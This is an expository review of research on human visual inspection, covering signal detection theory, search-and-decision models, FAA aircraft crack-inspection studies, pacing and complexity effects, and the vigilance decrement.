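Many remedies for missed defects work by moving the cut-off. Punishing inspectors for misses, or telling them to reject anything doubtful, gives them a reason to reject on less evidence. This could raise the imaginary inspector's hit rate from 80 to 95 percent, but the false-alarm rate would rise from 5 to 20 percent. In a batch of 10,000 items with 100 defective ones, the inspector would catch 15 more defects and reject 1,485 more good items. To catch 95 percent of defects while still rejecting only 5 percent of good items, the inspector would need a d′ of about 3.3. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the only way to raise the hit rate and lower the false-alarm rate together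 is to reduce the overlap between the curves. Magnification or training in what the defects look like might do that.

Moving the cut-off is still the right remedy if it was in the wrong place. Embrey describes a 1971 study by Sheehan and Drury in which people inspected steel hooks. Most of them used a strict cut-off for rejecting a hook, so they raised few false alarms but missed many defects, even though misses were the expensive error for that product.

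### Does the theory fit real inspectors?

The formula for d′ holds only if both curves are normal and equally wide. One hit rate and one false-alarm rate can't show whether they are, since some pair of equally wide normal curves will fit any two rates. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that to check this, a researcher has to ask for graded answers, such as "probably defective" or "certainly defective". Each boundary between grades acts as a separate cut-off and gives another point on the ROC curve. If the curves are normal, the points should fall on a straight line when *z*(hit rate) is plotted against *z*(false-alarm rate). The line's slope is 1 if the curves are equally wide, and less than 1 if defective items vary more than good ones.

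Ignoring the slope can lead to wrong conclusions. Embrey reproduces an example in which one person has hit rates of 50, 69 and 84 percent under three conditions, with false-alarm rates of 7, 31 and 69 percent. The usual formula gives d′ values of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, which suggests that the person's ability fell. But if the evidence from signals varies twice as widely as the evidence from noise, all three points lie on the same curve, and the person has only become more willing to report a signal.

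When Embrey reviewed the inspection research in 1976, very few studies had checked these assumptions. The earliest published one, by Wallack and Adams in 1969, had seven inspectors look for nicked conductors in batches of electrical cable. They calculated d′ and β without drawing the ROC curves, although they had the data to draw them. Embrey drew the curves and found that only two of the seven seemed to be straight lines, and the slopes of those two didn't support the assumption of equal widths.

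Other results were more favourable to the theory. Drury and Addison's 1973 study of a glassworks used 23 weeks of ordinary production records, and the points fitted straight lines with slopes close to 1. Embrey considered it the best application of the theory to inspection then available, but objected that combining the inspectors' results hid the differences between them. In the study of steel hooks, one inspector's results were far from everyone else's because she was rejecting hooks for a surface blemish that she should have ignored. She had misunderstood the standard, and neither d′ nor *c* represents that kind of error.

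Embrey then tested the theory on "scanners", people employed by the physics department at the University of Birmingham to examine photographs from bubble chambers. A bubble chamber is a container of liquefied gas in which beams of particles leave visible tracks. One experiment could produce perhaps a million photographs, and the scanners looked for the ones in which a particle had collided with something. In these photographs, new tracks branch off from the particle's path.

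Seven scanners, each with at least a year's experience, looked at real film, projected at 30 times its size, on their usual machines. They worked at their own pace and pressed one of two buttons to report whether each frame contained the target pattern. About one frame in five did. Embrey varied the pattern (two or four branching tracks) and the background noise, and divided each half-hour session into three ten-minute periods. This gave 126 pairs of hit and false-alarm rates.

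The 126 points did not fall on a line when plotted together. Embrey then separated them by scanner and period into 21 sets of six points, and a straight line fitted every set. The slopes implied that the evidence from frames with the pattern had, on average, 1.36 times the standard deviation of the evidence from frames without it. Embrey had expected the two standard deviations to be equal for experienced scanners, and attributed the difference partly to the wide variety of shapes the branching tracks could take.

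This supports the unequal-variance form of the theory, but not very strongly. A line is easy to fit to six scattered points. The points in each set also came from different patterns and noise conditions, and Embrey had not deliberately moved the scanners' cut-offs.

The change during the session is more persuasive. After the first ten minutes, the scanners found more of the patterns, but most of them also made more false alarms. Their average β fell from 3.36 to 2.59 and then to 2.20, with no significant change in d′, which suggests that they had become more willing to reject rather than better at detecting. Embrey thinks they began with an unusually strict cut-off because they knew they were being tested, then relaxed into their everyday one. However, the change was statistically significant for only three scanners, and one of those became stricter.

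Embrey also asked the scanning staff how much they valued each kind of correct verdict and how bad they considered each kind of error, and used the answers to calculate a best β of 2.2. The scanners averaged 2.71 in the experiment, which Embrey took as a sign that they were close to the optimum. But Embrey subtracted the figures for errors from the figures for correct verdicts, when the formula adds them. Adding them gives a best β below 2, so the scanners were stricter than the optimum by a wider margin than Embrey calculated.

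The theory did worse at Ilford, a manufacturer of photographic film. Examiners watched sample reels on a cinema screen, where a defect might appear for only a twenty-fifth of a second. In one experiment, three experienced examiners caught 38 percent of the defects of one type, and their results showed no sign of falling on a line. This was not a fair test of the theory, because Embrey couldn't always tell a false alarm from a correct response to some other defect nearby. The examiners also saw their job as deciding whether a whole reel was acceptable, and they weren't used to noting every flaw. Embrey suggested modelling their work as two decisions, one about each possible defect and one about the reel.

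The weapons inspectors still do worse than the imaginary one if the widths are unequal. If we assume the ratio of 1.36 from the bubble-chamber study, they would catch about 54 percent of defective tabs at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, instead of 41 percent, but that is still well below the imaginary inspector's 80 percent.

### Defects the inspector never looked at

A more serious objection is that inspectors often have to search for defects, whereas the simple theory assumes that they see the evidence on every item and only have to judge it. An inspector who never looks at the corner with the crack has no evidence about it, and will accept the part however willing they are to reject it.

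Search failures can also distort both measures. Suppose an inspector overlooks one defect in five, correctly judges 99 percent of the defects they find, and rejects 1 percent of good items. The judgement alone has a d′ of 4.65 and a *c* of 0. But the measured hit rate is only 79 percent, which gives a d′ of 3.14 and a *c* of +0.76. The inspector looks reluctant to reject, and a manager might respond by demanding more rejections. This would raise false alarms and catch hardly any more defects, because nearly all the misses are defects the inspector never saw.

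Visual search researchers have extended the theory to cover this. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with two thresholds. One is the amount of evidence a person needs before identifying something as a target, which corresponds to the cut-off in the simple theory. The other is how long the person keeps searching before answering that there is no target. An inspector who gives up too soon can catch more defects by searching for longer, which takes more time even if it adds no false alarms.

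Embrey's experiment could not separate the two stages, because it recorded only the total time spent on each frame. On average, the scanners took 7.4 seconds to pass a frame that had no pattern and 10.2 seconds to pass one whose pattern they missed. If they had not noticed these patterns at all, we might expect the two times to be similar. The extra 2.8 seconds suggests that they had often seen something and hesitated over it, although frames with missed patterns may have been more cluttered and slower to search.

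## Are defects missed in looking or in judging?

The eye takes in fine detail from only a small area at a time. An inspector's eye rests on one spot for a moment, which researchers call a fixation, then jumps to another. It gathers information only during fixations. The visual lobe is the area around the fixation point in which the inspector can notice a defect. The FAA report defines the edge of the lobe as the distance from that point at which the chance of detection is 50 percent.

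The size of the lobe depends on the defect as well as on the person. Larger defects, sharper edges and stronger contrast make detection more likely. An inspector might notice a missing rivet while looking well to one side of it, but have to look almost directly at a hairline crack. Eye-movement studies summarised by the FAA found that when inspectors took longer to find a fault, they had made more fixations, not longer ones, so extra time mainly lets the inspector look in more places.

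### Systematic and random search

Suppose a surface is 12 times the size of the lobe and has one defect, and each fixation takes a third of a second, including the jump to the next. For simplicity, suppose also that the inspector always notices a defect inside the lobe and never notices one outside it. An inspector who searches systematically looks at each of the 12 areas once, so they are certain to find the defect within four seconds and take about two seconds on average.

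An inspector who searches at random has no memory of where they have already looked. Each fixation has a 1 in 12 chance of landing on the defect, however many came before it. After 12 fixations the inspector has looked at some areas twice or more and at others not at all, and has found the defect with a probability of only about 63 percent. The chance of having found it by time *t* is approximately

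1 − exp(−*t*/τ),

where τ is the mean search time, here four seconds. The curve rises quickly at first and then levels off, because more and more fixations land on places the inspector has already checked.

*Two-component model of security inspection* (Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger, 2006) reports that real searches usually resemble the random model more closely than the systematic one. But *Human performance in sampling inspection* (1979) found that 60 students inspecting items at their own pace gave up at times that closely matched a model of systematic search.

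Both results could be right, because a search can follow a systematic plan and still be partly random. Some of the airline inspectors who examined the FAA's Boeing 737 searched this way. They could describe the pattern they were following, such as working through the fuselage one bay at a time, but they skipped around within each bay. They sometimes forgot where they had been after stopping to mark an obvious flaw.

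Neither model accounts for how a scene affects where people look. *Guided Search 6.0* (Wolfe, 2021) describes five kinds of information that guide attention, including the features of the target, what the person has seen before and the layout of the scene. An experienced inspector looks first where cracks usually form, which shortens the search for cracks in those places but doesn't help find a crack in an unusual place.

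### A model with two stages

Drury (1975), in *Inspection of Sheet Materials*, combined search with judgement in a single model. To reject a defective item, an inspector has to find the defect and then judge it correctly, so the hit rate is the product of the two chances:

hit rate by time *t* = [1 − exp(−*t*/τ)] × *P*,

where *P* is the chance that the inspector rejects a defect once they have found it. The table uses a τ of four seconds and a *P* of 90 percent.

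| Time spent searching | Defects never found | Found but accepted | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 37% | 6% | 57% |
| 8 seconds | 14% | 9% | 78% |
| 12 seconds | 5% | 10% | 86% |
| No limit | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The second four seconds of searching raise the hit rate by 21 percentage points, and the third four seconds raise it by only 8. More searching can't raise it above 90 percent, because the inspector wrongly judges a tenth of the defects they find to be acceptable. Most misses are search failures if the inspector spends less than about 9.6 seconds on an item, and errors of judgement if they spend longer. The same inspector checking the same product could therefore need either more time or a clearer standard, depending on how long they already spend on each item.

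False alarms also rise with search time, because an inspector has to find a harmless mark before mistaking it for a defect. Suppose each good item has one harmless speck that takes four seconds to find on average, and that an inspector who finds the speck mistakes it for a defect 5 percent of the time. The false-alarm rate would be about 3.2 percent after 4 seconds of searching, 4.3 percent after 8 seconds and 4.8 percent after 12 seconds, even though the inspector's standard stays the same.

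Later versions of the model subtract non-search time from *t*, which is the time the inspector needs to recognise the object, decide about it and respond. If non-search time is one second, the curve starts at one second instead of zero.

### How well does the model fit?

Drury first tested the model on flat glass. One experiment measured how well inspectors found known defects in sheets of glass. In another, inspectors looked directly at a small dot and decided whether it was above or below the required standard, so they had nothing to search for. Drury then used the results of both experiments to predict performance in the factory. This is a demanding test because the factory results aren't used to set the model's numbers.

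Spitz and Drury tested the model's predictions on sheet materials again in 1978. According to the FAA report, they found experimental evidence that search and decision are separate stages whose effects add together.

Most of the later tests used airport security screeners, who look for weapons and bombs in X-ray images of bags. The researchers calculated what share of each screener's hits were still to come at each moment. Under random search, this share should shrink by the same proportion every second, so its logarithm should fall in a straight line. The slope of the line gives the mean search time, and the point where it starts gives the non-search time. The researchers did the same for false alarms.

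Ghylin and colleagues tested 416 screeners on 40 images, half of which contained a bomb. The average *r*², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.82 for hits and 0.80 for false alarms. *Change of search time and non-search time in X-ray baggage screening* (Koller, Drury and Schwaninger, 2009) tested 193 screeners on 256 images and found higher averages, 0.96 for hits and 0.91 for false alarms.

In the largest test, *Large-scale validation of a security inspection model* (2007), Drury, Ghylin and Schwaninger analysed four existing data sets from two continents, covering 564 experienced screeners and 58 novices, and ran a new experiment with 22 screeners and 24 other people. They judged the model valid in all but one comparison. See and colleagues report the fits as correlations above 0.8 in all but one case across 11 data sets. A correlation of 0.8 is an *r*² of 0.64, so some of these fits may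 have been much looser than Koller's averages.

These fits support the shape of the curve, but they don't show which stage caused the misses. Koller and colleagues set *P* equal to each screener's overall hit rate, whereas Drury had estimated it for the dots from a separate judgement task. The overall hit rate is already lower if the screener stopped searching too soon, so a bomb the screener never looked at would lower *P* by as much as a bomb the screener mistook for a radio.

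The time screeners took to clear a bag is also hard to reconcile with the model. Clearing a bag by systematic search should take about twice as long as finding a threat, because on average the threat turns up halfway through. Random search should make the ratio a little higher. But in the study by Ghylin and colleagues, screeners without special training took 10.0 seconds to clear a harmless bag and 9.1 seconds to find a bomb. The paper attributes the small difference to non-search time, which adds to both figures. But the search times would have a ratio of two only if non-search time were 8.2 seconds, which leaves 0.9 seconds to find the bomb. Trained screeners took 8.4 and 5.7 seconds, so their non-search time would have to be 3.0 seconds, which is more believable.

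### Twelve inspectors and a Boeing 737

Researchers need to watch inspectors at work to find out where misses come from. The FAA did this in early 1995, when 12 working inspectors from four airlines each spent two days in a hangar in Albuquerque with a Boeing 737 that had entered service in 1968 and made more than 46,000 flights. The researchers gave each inspector a flashlight, mirrors and magnifiers and asked them to work at their normal pace, as if on a team doing a major overhaul. The inspectors marked flaws with numbered stickers while one observer took notes and another filmed.

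Nine of the ten jobs were on the aircraft. The tenth used 38.5 feet of test panels that imitated the overlapping joints in a 737's skin. The panels had 117 cracks that were long enough to be seen growing from beneath the rivets, and the researchers knew where each one was. The panels also had 382 places where an inspector could report a crack that did not exist.

On average, the inspectors found 46 percent of the cracks and made false reports at 3 percent of the places without cracks. The best inspector found 77 cracks and the worst found 22. The average is slightly too low because one inspector mostly marked cracked rivets without saying how many cracks each one had. The false reports were less serious than they may seem, since inspectors often said they would check a doubtful rivet with an eddy-current instrument before anyone repaired it.

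Longer cracks were easier to find. The FAA report estimates how long a crack had to be, measured from the rivet shank, for each inspector to find it 90 percent of the time. That length was between 0.16 and 0.36 inches for 11 inspectors and 0.91 inches for the twelfth. A typical eddy-current inspection of the same panels reached 90 percent detection at about 0.10 inches.

On the aircraft itself, a crack's length explained very little about whether inspectors found it. From the combined results of all the inspectors, the researchers estimated that inspectors had an even chance of finding a crack in the panels when it was 0.13 inches long, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.14 inches. For cracks on the aircraft, the estimate was 4.5 inches, with an interval of 2 to 72 inches. The panels had one kind of crack in one kind of place, whereas the cracks on the aircraft were in many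 different structures, some of them behind other parts.

Success on one job was also a poor predictor of success on another. Inspector 9 found the most cracks in the panels but the fewest flaws on the aircraft, 10 of the 64 listed. The observers noticed that this inspector avoided uncomfortable positions and often looked from further away, where less detail is visible. Inspector 2 found the fewest cracks in the panels but tied for the most flaws on the aircraft, with 34.

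The videos help to explain Inspector 2's results. If an inspector paused at a rivet and moved the flashlight or their head to get another view, the researchers took this as the start of a decision. They therefore counted a cracked rivet that the inspector passed without pausing as a search failure, and one that the inspector examined but did not report as a decision failure. The table shows the results for the 11 inspectors with usable tapes.

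| Inspector | Cracked rivets passed without a pause | Examined but not reported | Reported | Good rivets reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 18% | 51% | 2% |
| 2 | 51% | 29% | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 47% | 17% | 36% | 4% |
| 4 | 44% | 4% | 52% | 2% |
| 5 | 52% | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| 6 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 5% |
| 7 | 47% | 0% | 53% | 0% |
| 8 | 56% | 2% | 42% | 7% |
| 10 | 54% | 12% | 34% | 1% |
| 11 | 54% | 3% | 43% | 1% |
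| 12 | 54% | 8% | 38% | 1% |

Every inspector missed more cracks in searching than in judging, and search failures made up about 85 percent of all misses. Inspector 2 searched no worse than several others but was far less likely to report a cracked rivet after examining it. On the aircraft, though, Inspector 2 reported 12 of the 13 most obvious flaws. The FAA report suggests that the cracks in the panels did not look the way this inspector expected.

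The 85 percent figure may be too high, because inspectors can make a decision without a noticeable pause. An inspector who noticed a faint line and dismissed it as a scratch within a fraction of a second would count as having found nothing. Inspector 6 reported every rivet they paused over, cracked or not, which suggests that they made some of their decisions before pausing. Still, about 40 percent of the supposed search failures would have to be quick dismissals for looking and judging to account for equal shares of the missed defects.

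The inspectors stopped to examine about 52 percent of the cracked rivets on average. If they searched at random, then by Drury's formula they would have needed roughly three times as long to reach 90 percent. They would probably have needed even longer, because short cracks take longer to find than long ones and would make up most of the cracks left to find.

Yet the slower inspectors did not do better on the panels. Inspector 5 took 95 minutes and found 57 cracks, while Inspector 7 took 30 minutes and found 69, with fewer false reports. This is consistent with the model, which describes what happens when the same person searches for longer. Inspectors with a larger visual lobe, or a better idea of where to look, can finish sooner and still find more.

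A separate experiment with some of the same panels supports the idea that the lobe matters. Twelve aircraft inspectors and 12 other maintenance workers, including mechanics, searched for cracks, and those who did better on a test of peripheral vision found more of them (the correlation between test time and detection was −0.61). But the 12 inspectors in the main study did not show the same clear pattern, and on the tie-clips, those with worse peripheral vision found slightly more cracks.

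### Where each stage fails

See and colleagues consider search the part of inspection least likely to have a high success rate. Search fails more often when the surface is large and the defects are small and could be almost anywhere. The circuit boards compared earlier fit this pattern, since inspectors caught far fewer of the impurities, which can be anywhere on the board, than of the soldering defects.

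Knowing where to look can remove most of the search. Two of the cracks on the 737 were in matching places on the left and right sides, in an area most of the inspectors knew as a common trouble spot. Eleven of the 12 inspectors found both, and several had predicted cracks there before they looked. But this knowledge can also stop a search too early. The observers saw one inspector search with a magnifying glass for an expected crack and miss a clearly visible 1.5-inch crack three inches above it.

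An obvious defect can have the same effect. All 12 inspectors reported a frame that had broken in two, but only three reported a clearly visible crack about five inches away. At least one inspector moved on after seeing the break because the whole frame would need repair anyway. That reasoning holds only if whoever repairs the frame also finds the crack.

Judgement is the main problem when the inspector can hardly avoid seeing the feature. The people who judged photographs of solder drops at IBM barely had to search, yet they accepted most of the undersized drops. A longer look would not have helped them, because they were applying the wrong standard. Judgement also accounts for a larger share of misses when inspectors have plenty of time, as in the last rows of the table for Drury's model.

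Baggage screening is harder to classify because a screener can look straight at a bomb and not recognise it. Ghylin and colleagues found no significant difference between the time screeners took to clear a harmless bag and the time they took to pass one containing a bomb. This suggests that most of the missed bombs never aroused suspicion, either because the screeners did not look at them or because they looked and saw an ordinary object. Embrey's bubble-chamber scanners, by contrast, seemed to hesitate over the patterns they missed. Koller and colleagues found that six months of recognition training affected non-search time for guns, knives, bombs and other threats, but affected search time only for bombs and other threats. For guns and knives, at least, the training seems to have changed how quickly screeners recognised an item more than how quickly they found it.

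## What do time limits and complicated items do to detection?

On many production lines, a conveyor belt or a quota limits how long the inspector can look at each item, which researchers call pacing. Inspectors miss more defects when they have less time, because they run out of time before finding some of them, and complicated items make the shortage worse. Extra time doesn't fully solve either problem.

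### Working faster

Drury compared seven studies in *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973) and found similar results across products, which included coins, glass bottles, food and sheet glass, according to Embrey. When inspectors had more time for each item, they rejected more of the faulty items and also more of the good ones.

Speeding up a line can therefore make a factory's goods seem better to a manager who looks only at the number of rejects. In the earlier worked example of the two-stage model, cutting the search from 12 seconds to 4 lowers the hit rate from 86 to 57 percent and the false-alarm rate from 4.8 to 3.2 percent. In a batch of 10,000 items with 100 defective ones, rejects would fall from about 561 to 374.

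Cochran, Purswell and Hoag (1973) studied viewing time on a conveyor together with lighting, contrast and movement. A viewing time of 0.25 seconds significantly affected performance, but 0.5 seconds did not. Purswell and Hoag concluded that half a second is probably enough for simple tasks. Half a second allows only one or two fixations, so it suits items that an inspector can take in almost at a glance.

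Half a second was not enough time in a slightly harder task. *A Study of Self-Paced and Machine-Paced Inspection* (Schlegel and Beneke, 1986) tested 12 students on displays of a cross made of the letter I, surrounded by 100 scattered zeros and a frame of plus signs. About half of the displays were faulty, with the cross one position off-centre, an extra letter on its vertical arm, or a T in place of an I. Six students saw each display for a fixed time, and the other six worked at their own pace. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, with average response times for the self-paced students.

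| Condition | Looking for one kind of defect | Looking for three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time, 0.5 seconds | 88% | 83% |
| Fixed time, 1 second | 95% | 86% |
| Own pace, told to be fast | 96% (0.76 seconds) | 90% (1.04 seconds) |
| Own pace, told to be accurate | 96% (0.93 seconds) | 94% (1.68 seconds) |

Doubling the fixed viewing time raised the overall share of correct judgments from 85 to 90 percent. Schlegel and Beneke don't report misses and false alarms separately, so we can't tell which kind of error the extra time prevented.

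Conveyor speed also affects how sharply inspectors see, because people see less detail in moving objects. Purswell and Hoag thought that most inspection involves movement of 10 to 30 degrees per second across the inspector's view, a range in which performance changes little. For someone half a metre from the belt, that is about 9 to 26 centimetres per second. In an experiment by Lion and others (1975), people found more broken patterns on plastic discs when the discs came in three lanes than when the same number came in one lane moving three times as fast. Embrey attributes the difference to the single lane's speed, although that speed was 18 centimetres per second, well inside Purswell and Hoag's range for someone half a metre away.

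### Losing control of the pace

Sury reported in 1964 that letting a machine set the pace could harm inspectors' performance even when it ran at the rate they had kept up on their own, so speed alone can't explain the harm.

One possible reason is that a fixed interval gives some items more time than they need and others too little. Suppose that half the circuit boards on a line take two seconds to search completely and half take six, and that each kind has the same number of defects. If the belt allows four seconds per board, the inspector has two seconds left over on each simple board but leaves a third of each complicated one unsearched. A systematic inspector who never misjudged a defect would find 83 percent of them. Spending two seconds on each simple board and six on each complicated one would let the inspector find them all in the same total time.

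This explanation works much less well if people search at random. Under the random-search formula, the hit rate rounds to 68 percent both on the fixed belt and with the best division of the same total time. Spending two seconds on the simple boards and six on the complicated ones would lower it to 63 percent. Real searches are usually closer to random than to systematic, so the freedom to divide up the time may not be self-paced inspectors' main advantage.

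Eskew and Riche (1982) tested control more directly, in an experiment that Schlegel and Beneke describe. Two people inspected the same items at the same time, but only one decided when the next item appeared. Both had equally long to look at each item, yet the person in control did better. Having control might help people concentrate. The person in control might also have moved on only when ready, which could have interrupted the other's search.

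McFarling and Heimstra (1975) had people inspect 255 slides of printed circuits. For half of the people, a machine set the pace at about 12 seconds per slide, for a session of 52 minutes. The others set their own pace but were told to try to finish in 52 minutes. The self-paced group found more defects and rated the work as less uncomfortable.

Schlegel and Beneke also thought their own results supported self-pacing. Students working at their own pace took 1.1 seconds on average and got 94 percent of verdicts right, compared with 90 percent for those given a fixed one second. But the difference was not statistically significant, and with six students in each group, it could easily have come from who was in which group.

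Not every study has found that time limits reduce accuracy. In *The effects of pacing on complex decision making inspection performance*, 12 people learned to sort a simulated product into four quality grades, then worked under six pacing conditions that differed in speed and in how rigid the timing was. Their accuracy did not fall in any of the six. Of the measures taken, only heart rate variability, an index of mental effort, changed with pacing. People may be able to maintain accuracy by working harder, at least for the length of an experiment. The task also seems to have depended mainly on judgement, and time limits should do the most harm when an inspector has to search.

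### What makes an item complicated?

Embrey considers Harris (1966) the clearest evidence that complexity lowers detection. Experienced judges rated ten pieces of equipment for complexity, and there was a strong correlation between higher ratings and inspectors finding fewer defects. But the pieces may also have differed in size, familiarity and the kinds of defect they contained, so the correlation doesn't show which of these made the defects hard to find. Purswell and others (1972) found a similar relationship in a more artificial task, removing grids of geometrical patterns from a conveyor.

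The judges' ratings in Harris's study closely followed the number of major parts in each piece of equipment. Counting parts is convenient but leaves out how they are arranged. At the Royal Mint, Fox (1964) found that inspectors did considerably better when coins lay on the conveyor in a regular pattern than at random. Fox thought a bad coin stood out better against a regular background. Embrey points out that a random layout may take longer to search, and doubts that an experiment could separate the two explanations.

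Williges and Streeter (1971) tested both layouts with 600 transparent discs, a few of which had pinholes. Overall, the layout made no significant difference, and many participants said afterwards that they hadn't noticed there were two. But when a machine set the pace, people found significantly more pinholes in the regular layout. This fits the idea that people need more time to inspect a disordered layout, which they can take when they set their own pace.

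Background clutter makes defects harder to notice when they resemble it. Embrey suggests that researchers might measure this resemblance by counting the features a defect shares with its background, but doesn't develop such a measure. For displays of many small items, Bloomfield (1975) described a rule that average search time is inversely proportional to the square of the visible difference between defective and good items. By this rule, if faulty buttons differ from good ones by half as much, they take four times as long to find on average.

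An item can also be complicated because many different things could be wrong with it. *Task complexity in visual inspection* (1986) tested this with 18 industrial quality-control staff and 48 students. The number of fault types had a large effect on search. Whether the faults were judged by the same standard or different ones mainly affected decisions. It made no difference whether faults could occur anywhere on the item or only in part of it. This is surprising, because the circuit-board inspectors missed many impurities when these could be anywhere on the board. The professionals did not perform significantly differently from the students.

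These kinds of complexity are hard to combine into one score. A large panel with one possible fault and a small connector with twelve could get the same score, although the panel needs more searching and the connector needs more knowledge of the standards.

### Looking for one kind of defect at a time

If looking for several kinds of defect at once is harder than looking for one, an inspector could check for each kind separately. In Schlegel and Beneke's experiment, students with a fixed viewing time did significantly better when they looked for only one kind. Their experiment was based on one by Geyer, Patel and Perry (1979), in which people looking for any of three kinds were consistently two seconds slower.

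Separate checks take longer in total, though. In Schlegel and Beneke's study, students working at their own pace took 0.84 seconds to check for one kind of defect and 1.36 seconds to check for three. Three separate checks would take about 2.5 seconds, 85 percent more than the combined check.

Checking for each kind of defect separately also creates more chances to reject a good item. The self-paced students were right 96 percent of the time when looking for one kind of defect and 92 percent when looking for three. If their miss and false alarm rates were equal, separate checks would raise the hit rate from 92 to at least 96 percent. But if false alarms on the three checks were also independent, about 12 percent of good displays would fail at least one, compared with 8 percent in a combined check. Separate checks could still be worthwhile for a product in which misses are very expensive.

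Schlegel and Beneke recommend putting more than one inspector at each station when there are several kinds of flaw to find. Giving each inspector one kind to look for would avoid slowing the line, but their experiment tested only people working alone.

### Missing the second defect

Finding one defect can make an inspector less likely to find another on the same item. In work by Powers and others (1973), cited by Embrey, people interpreting images often detected far fewer of the remaining targets once they had found the first. Radiologists call a similar pattern "satisfaction of search".

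People tend to find the most obvious defect first, so the remaining ones are harder to find on average. This may cause part of the drop, separately from any effect of the first find. To rule this out, a researcher would need to compare how often people find the same defect when it is alone and when it is next to another.

The simplest explanation for any remaining drop is that people stop looking once they find a defect, as at least one airline inspector did after seeing the broken frame on the Boeing 737. Stopping is sensible on a line where one defect is enough to scrap an item, but not where someone will repair it.

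Pacing can produce the same result even when the inspector keeps looking. Suppose that two defects each take four seconds to find on average and that the belt allows eight seconds per item. The inspector has an 86 percent chance of finding either defect if it is the only one on an item. If both are present and marking the first takes three seconds, the inspector has only five seconds left to search, and the chance of finding the other falls to 71 percent. Letting the inspector stop the belt while marking a defect would remove this loss.

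These misses could also explain some of the fall in detection that Harris found with more complicated equipment. Harris counted the defects that inspectors found, not the items they rejected. If the more complicated equipment had more defects per unit, inspectors who stopped after finding the first one would have missed more of them.

### Can more time make up for complexity?

McFarling and Heimstra found that people took longer to inspect more complicated circuits but still missed more defects. The self-paced group slowed down more than the machine-paced group as the circuits became more complicated. Embrey concluded that lack of time could not fully explain the missed defects, and that complicated circuits might also make defects harder to perceive.

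That may be right, but the self-paced group was also under some time pressure, since its members had been asked to finish in 52 minutes. Even without a deadline, people have a reason to stop early, because longer searching brings diminishing returns.

We can calculate where an inspector should stop if the aim is to keep the total cost of misses and inspection time as low as possible. Let *p* be the defect rate, *P* the chance of rejecting a defect once it is found, τ the mean search time, and *M* the cost of a miss, expressed in seconds of the inspector's time. If we ignore false alarms, the best time to stop is when another second of searching costs as much as it is expected to save:

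*t* = τ × ln(*pPM* / τ).

Suppose 1 percent of boards are defective, *P* is 90 percent, and a miss is as bad as losing an hour of the inspector's time, so *M* is 3,600.

| Mean search time | Best time to stop | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds (simple board) | 8.4 seconds | 79% |
| 8 seconds (complicated board) | 11.2 seconds | 68% |

An inspector who followed this rule would spend longer on the complicated boards and still miss more of their defects, as McFarling and Heimstra observed. Raising detection back to 79 percent would take about 16.7 seconds per board, and at these costs the extra time would be worth more than catching the additional defects.

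Schlegel and Beneke's results suggest that, when the display is small, extra time can make up for much of the difficulty of looking for several kinds of defect. Students in their study did six percentage points worse with three kinds of defect than with one when told to be fast, but only two points worse when told to be accurate. The improvement took an extra 0.64 seconds per display.

Extra time helps inspectors much less when complexity affects their judgement. A factory might therefore give inspectors more time on items with many possible faults, but simplify its standards if those standards differ between faults.

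A factory can also make the item easier to search. *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry* argues that people become less accurate as they speed up on a given task, but that changes to the system can improve both quality and output. In the table above, a layout that halved the search time for a complicated board would raise the best hit rate from 68 to 79 percent and save the inspector almost three seconds per board.

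## Do inspectors get worse as they tire?

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to look for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched their screens, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. The research that followed is the main reason to expect factory inspectors to get worse during a shift, although researchers still disagree about whether they do.

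In Mackworth's experiment, people watched a pointer move around a dial in small steps and reported whenever it made a double step. Purswell and Hoag give error rates of 15.7, 25.8, 26.8 and 28.0 percent for the four half-hours of a two-hour session. In a second, hour-long study, the error rate rose from 24.2 to 30.4 percent.

Researchers call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. Most of it happens early, much sooner than people usually tire from a day's work. In the two-hour session, more than four-fifths of the increase in errors came between the first half-hour and the second. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, cites a 1974 estimate that the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

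### Why detection falls

One explanation is that monotonous watching lowers arousal, so people become drowsy. Another is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource faster than it can recover. A third is that people see the signals as well as before but adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them.

Broadbent and Gregory tested the third explanation in 1965 by asking people to watch regular flashes of light and pick out slightly brighter ones. They found no fall in d′ over time. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, quotes a 1977 survey by Swets which found that a stricter criterion often accounted for the whole decline. The stricter criterion may have little to do with fatigue, because people who expect many signals and then see few have good reason to demand more evidence.

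But Jane Mackworth and Taylor found in 1963 that sensitivity (d′) fell over time when people watched for brief pauses in a moving clock hand. A 1995 meta-analysis led by See found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025) gives a reason for caution about these results. A person who stops paying attention for a while reports neither real signals nor false ones. The imaginary inspector from earlier rejects 80 percent of defective items and 5 percent of good ones. If this inspector daydreams through a quarter of the items and accepts them all, the hit rate falls to 60 percent and the false-alarm rate to 3.75 percent. The usual formulas then give a d′ of 2.03 instead of 2.49, and a *c* of +0.76 instead of +0.40. The inspector seems to have become both less able to see defects and more reluctant to report them,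 although neither is true for the items they looked at.

It is also hard to tell whether performance falls because of low arousal or depleted attention. Norman Mackworth found that a telephone call during the session could restore performance, while urging people to be attentive had no effect. A phone call provides little rest, so this fits low arousal better. But people rate watching tasks as more demanding than mental arithmetic, and in a 1971 experiment participants' stress hormones rose during a three-hour watch. This suggests that watching is hard work, although some of the work may be the effort of staying awake.

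### Does it happen in factories?

Smith and Lucaccini argued in 1969 that nobody had demonstrated a vigilance decrement in industry. They thought people got worse in laboratories because they had little motivation to continue with a meaningless task, while real inspection was complex enough to keep people alert. According to Embrey, Belt tested this idea directly in 1971 by having the same people do a laboratory watching task and a realistic simulation of industrial inspection. Their detection fell during the laboratory task but stayed constant during the simulation. Based on their comments, Belt attributed the difference to greater motivation in the simulation.

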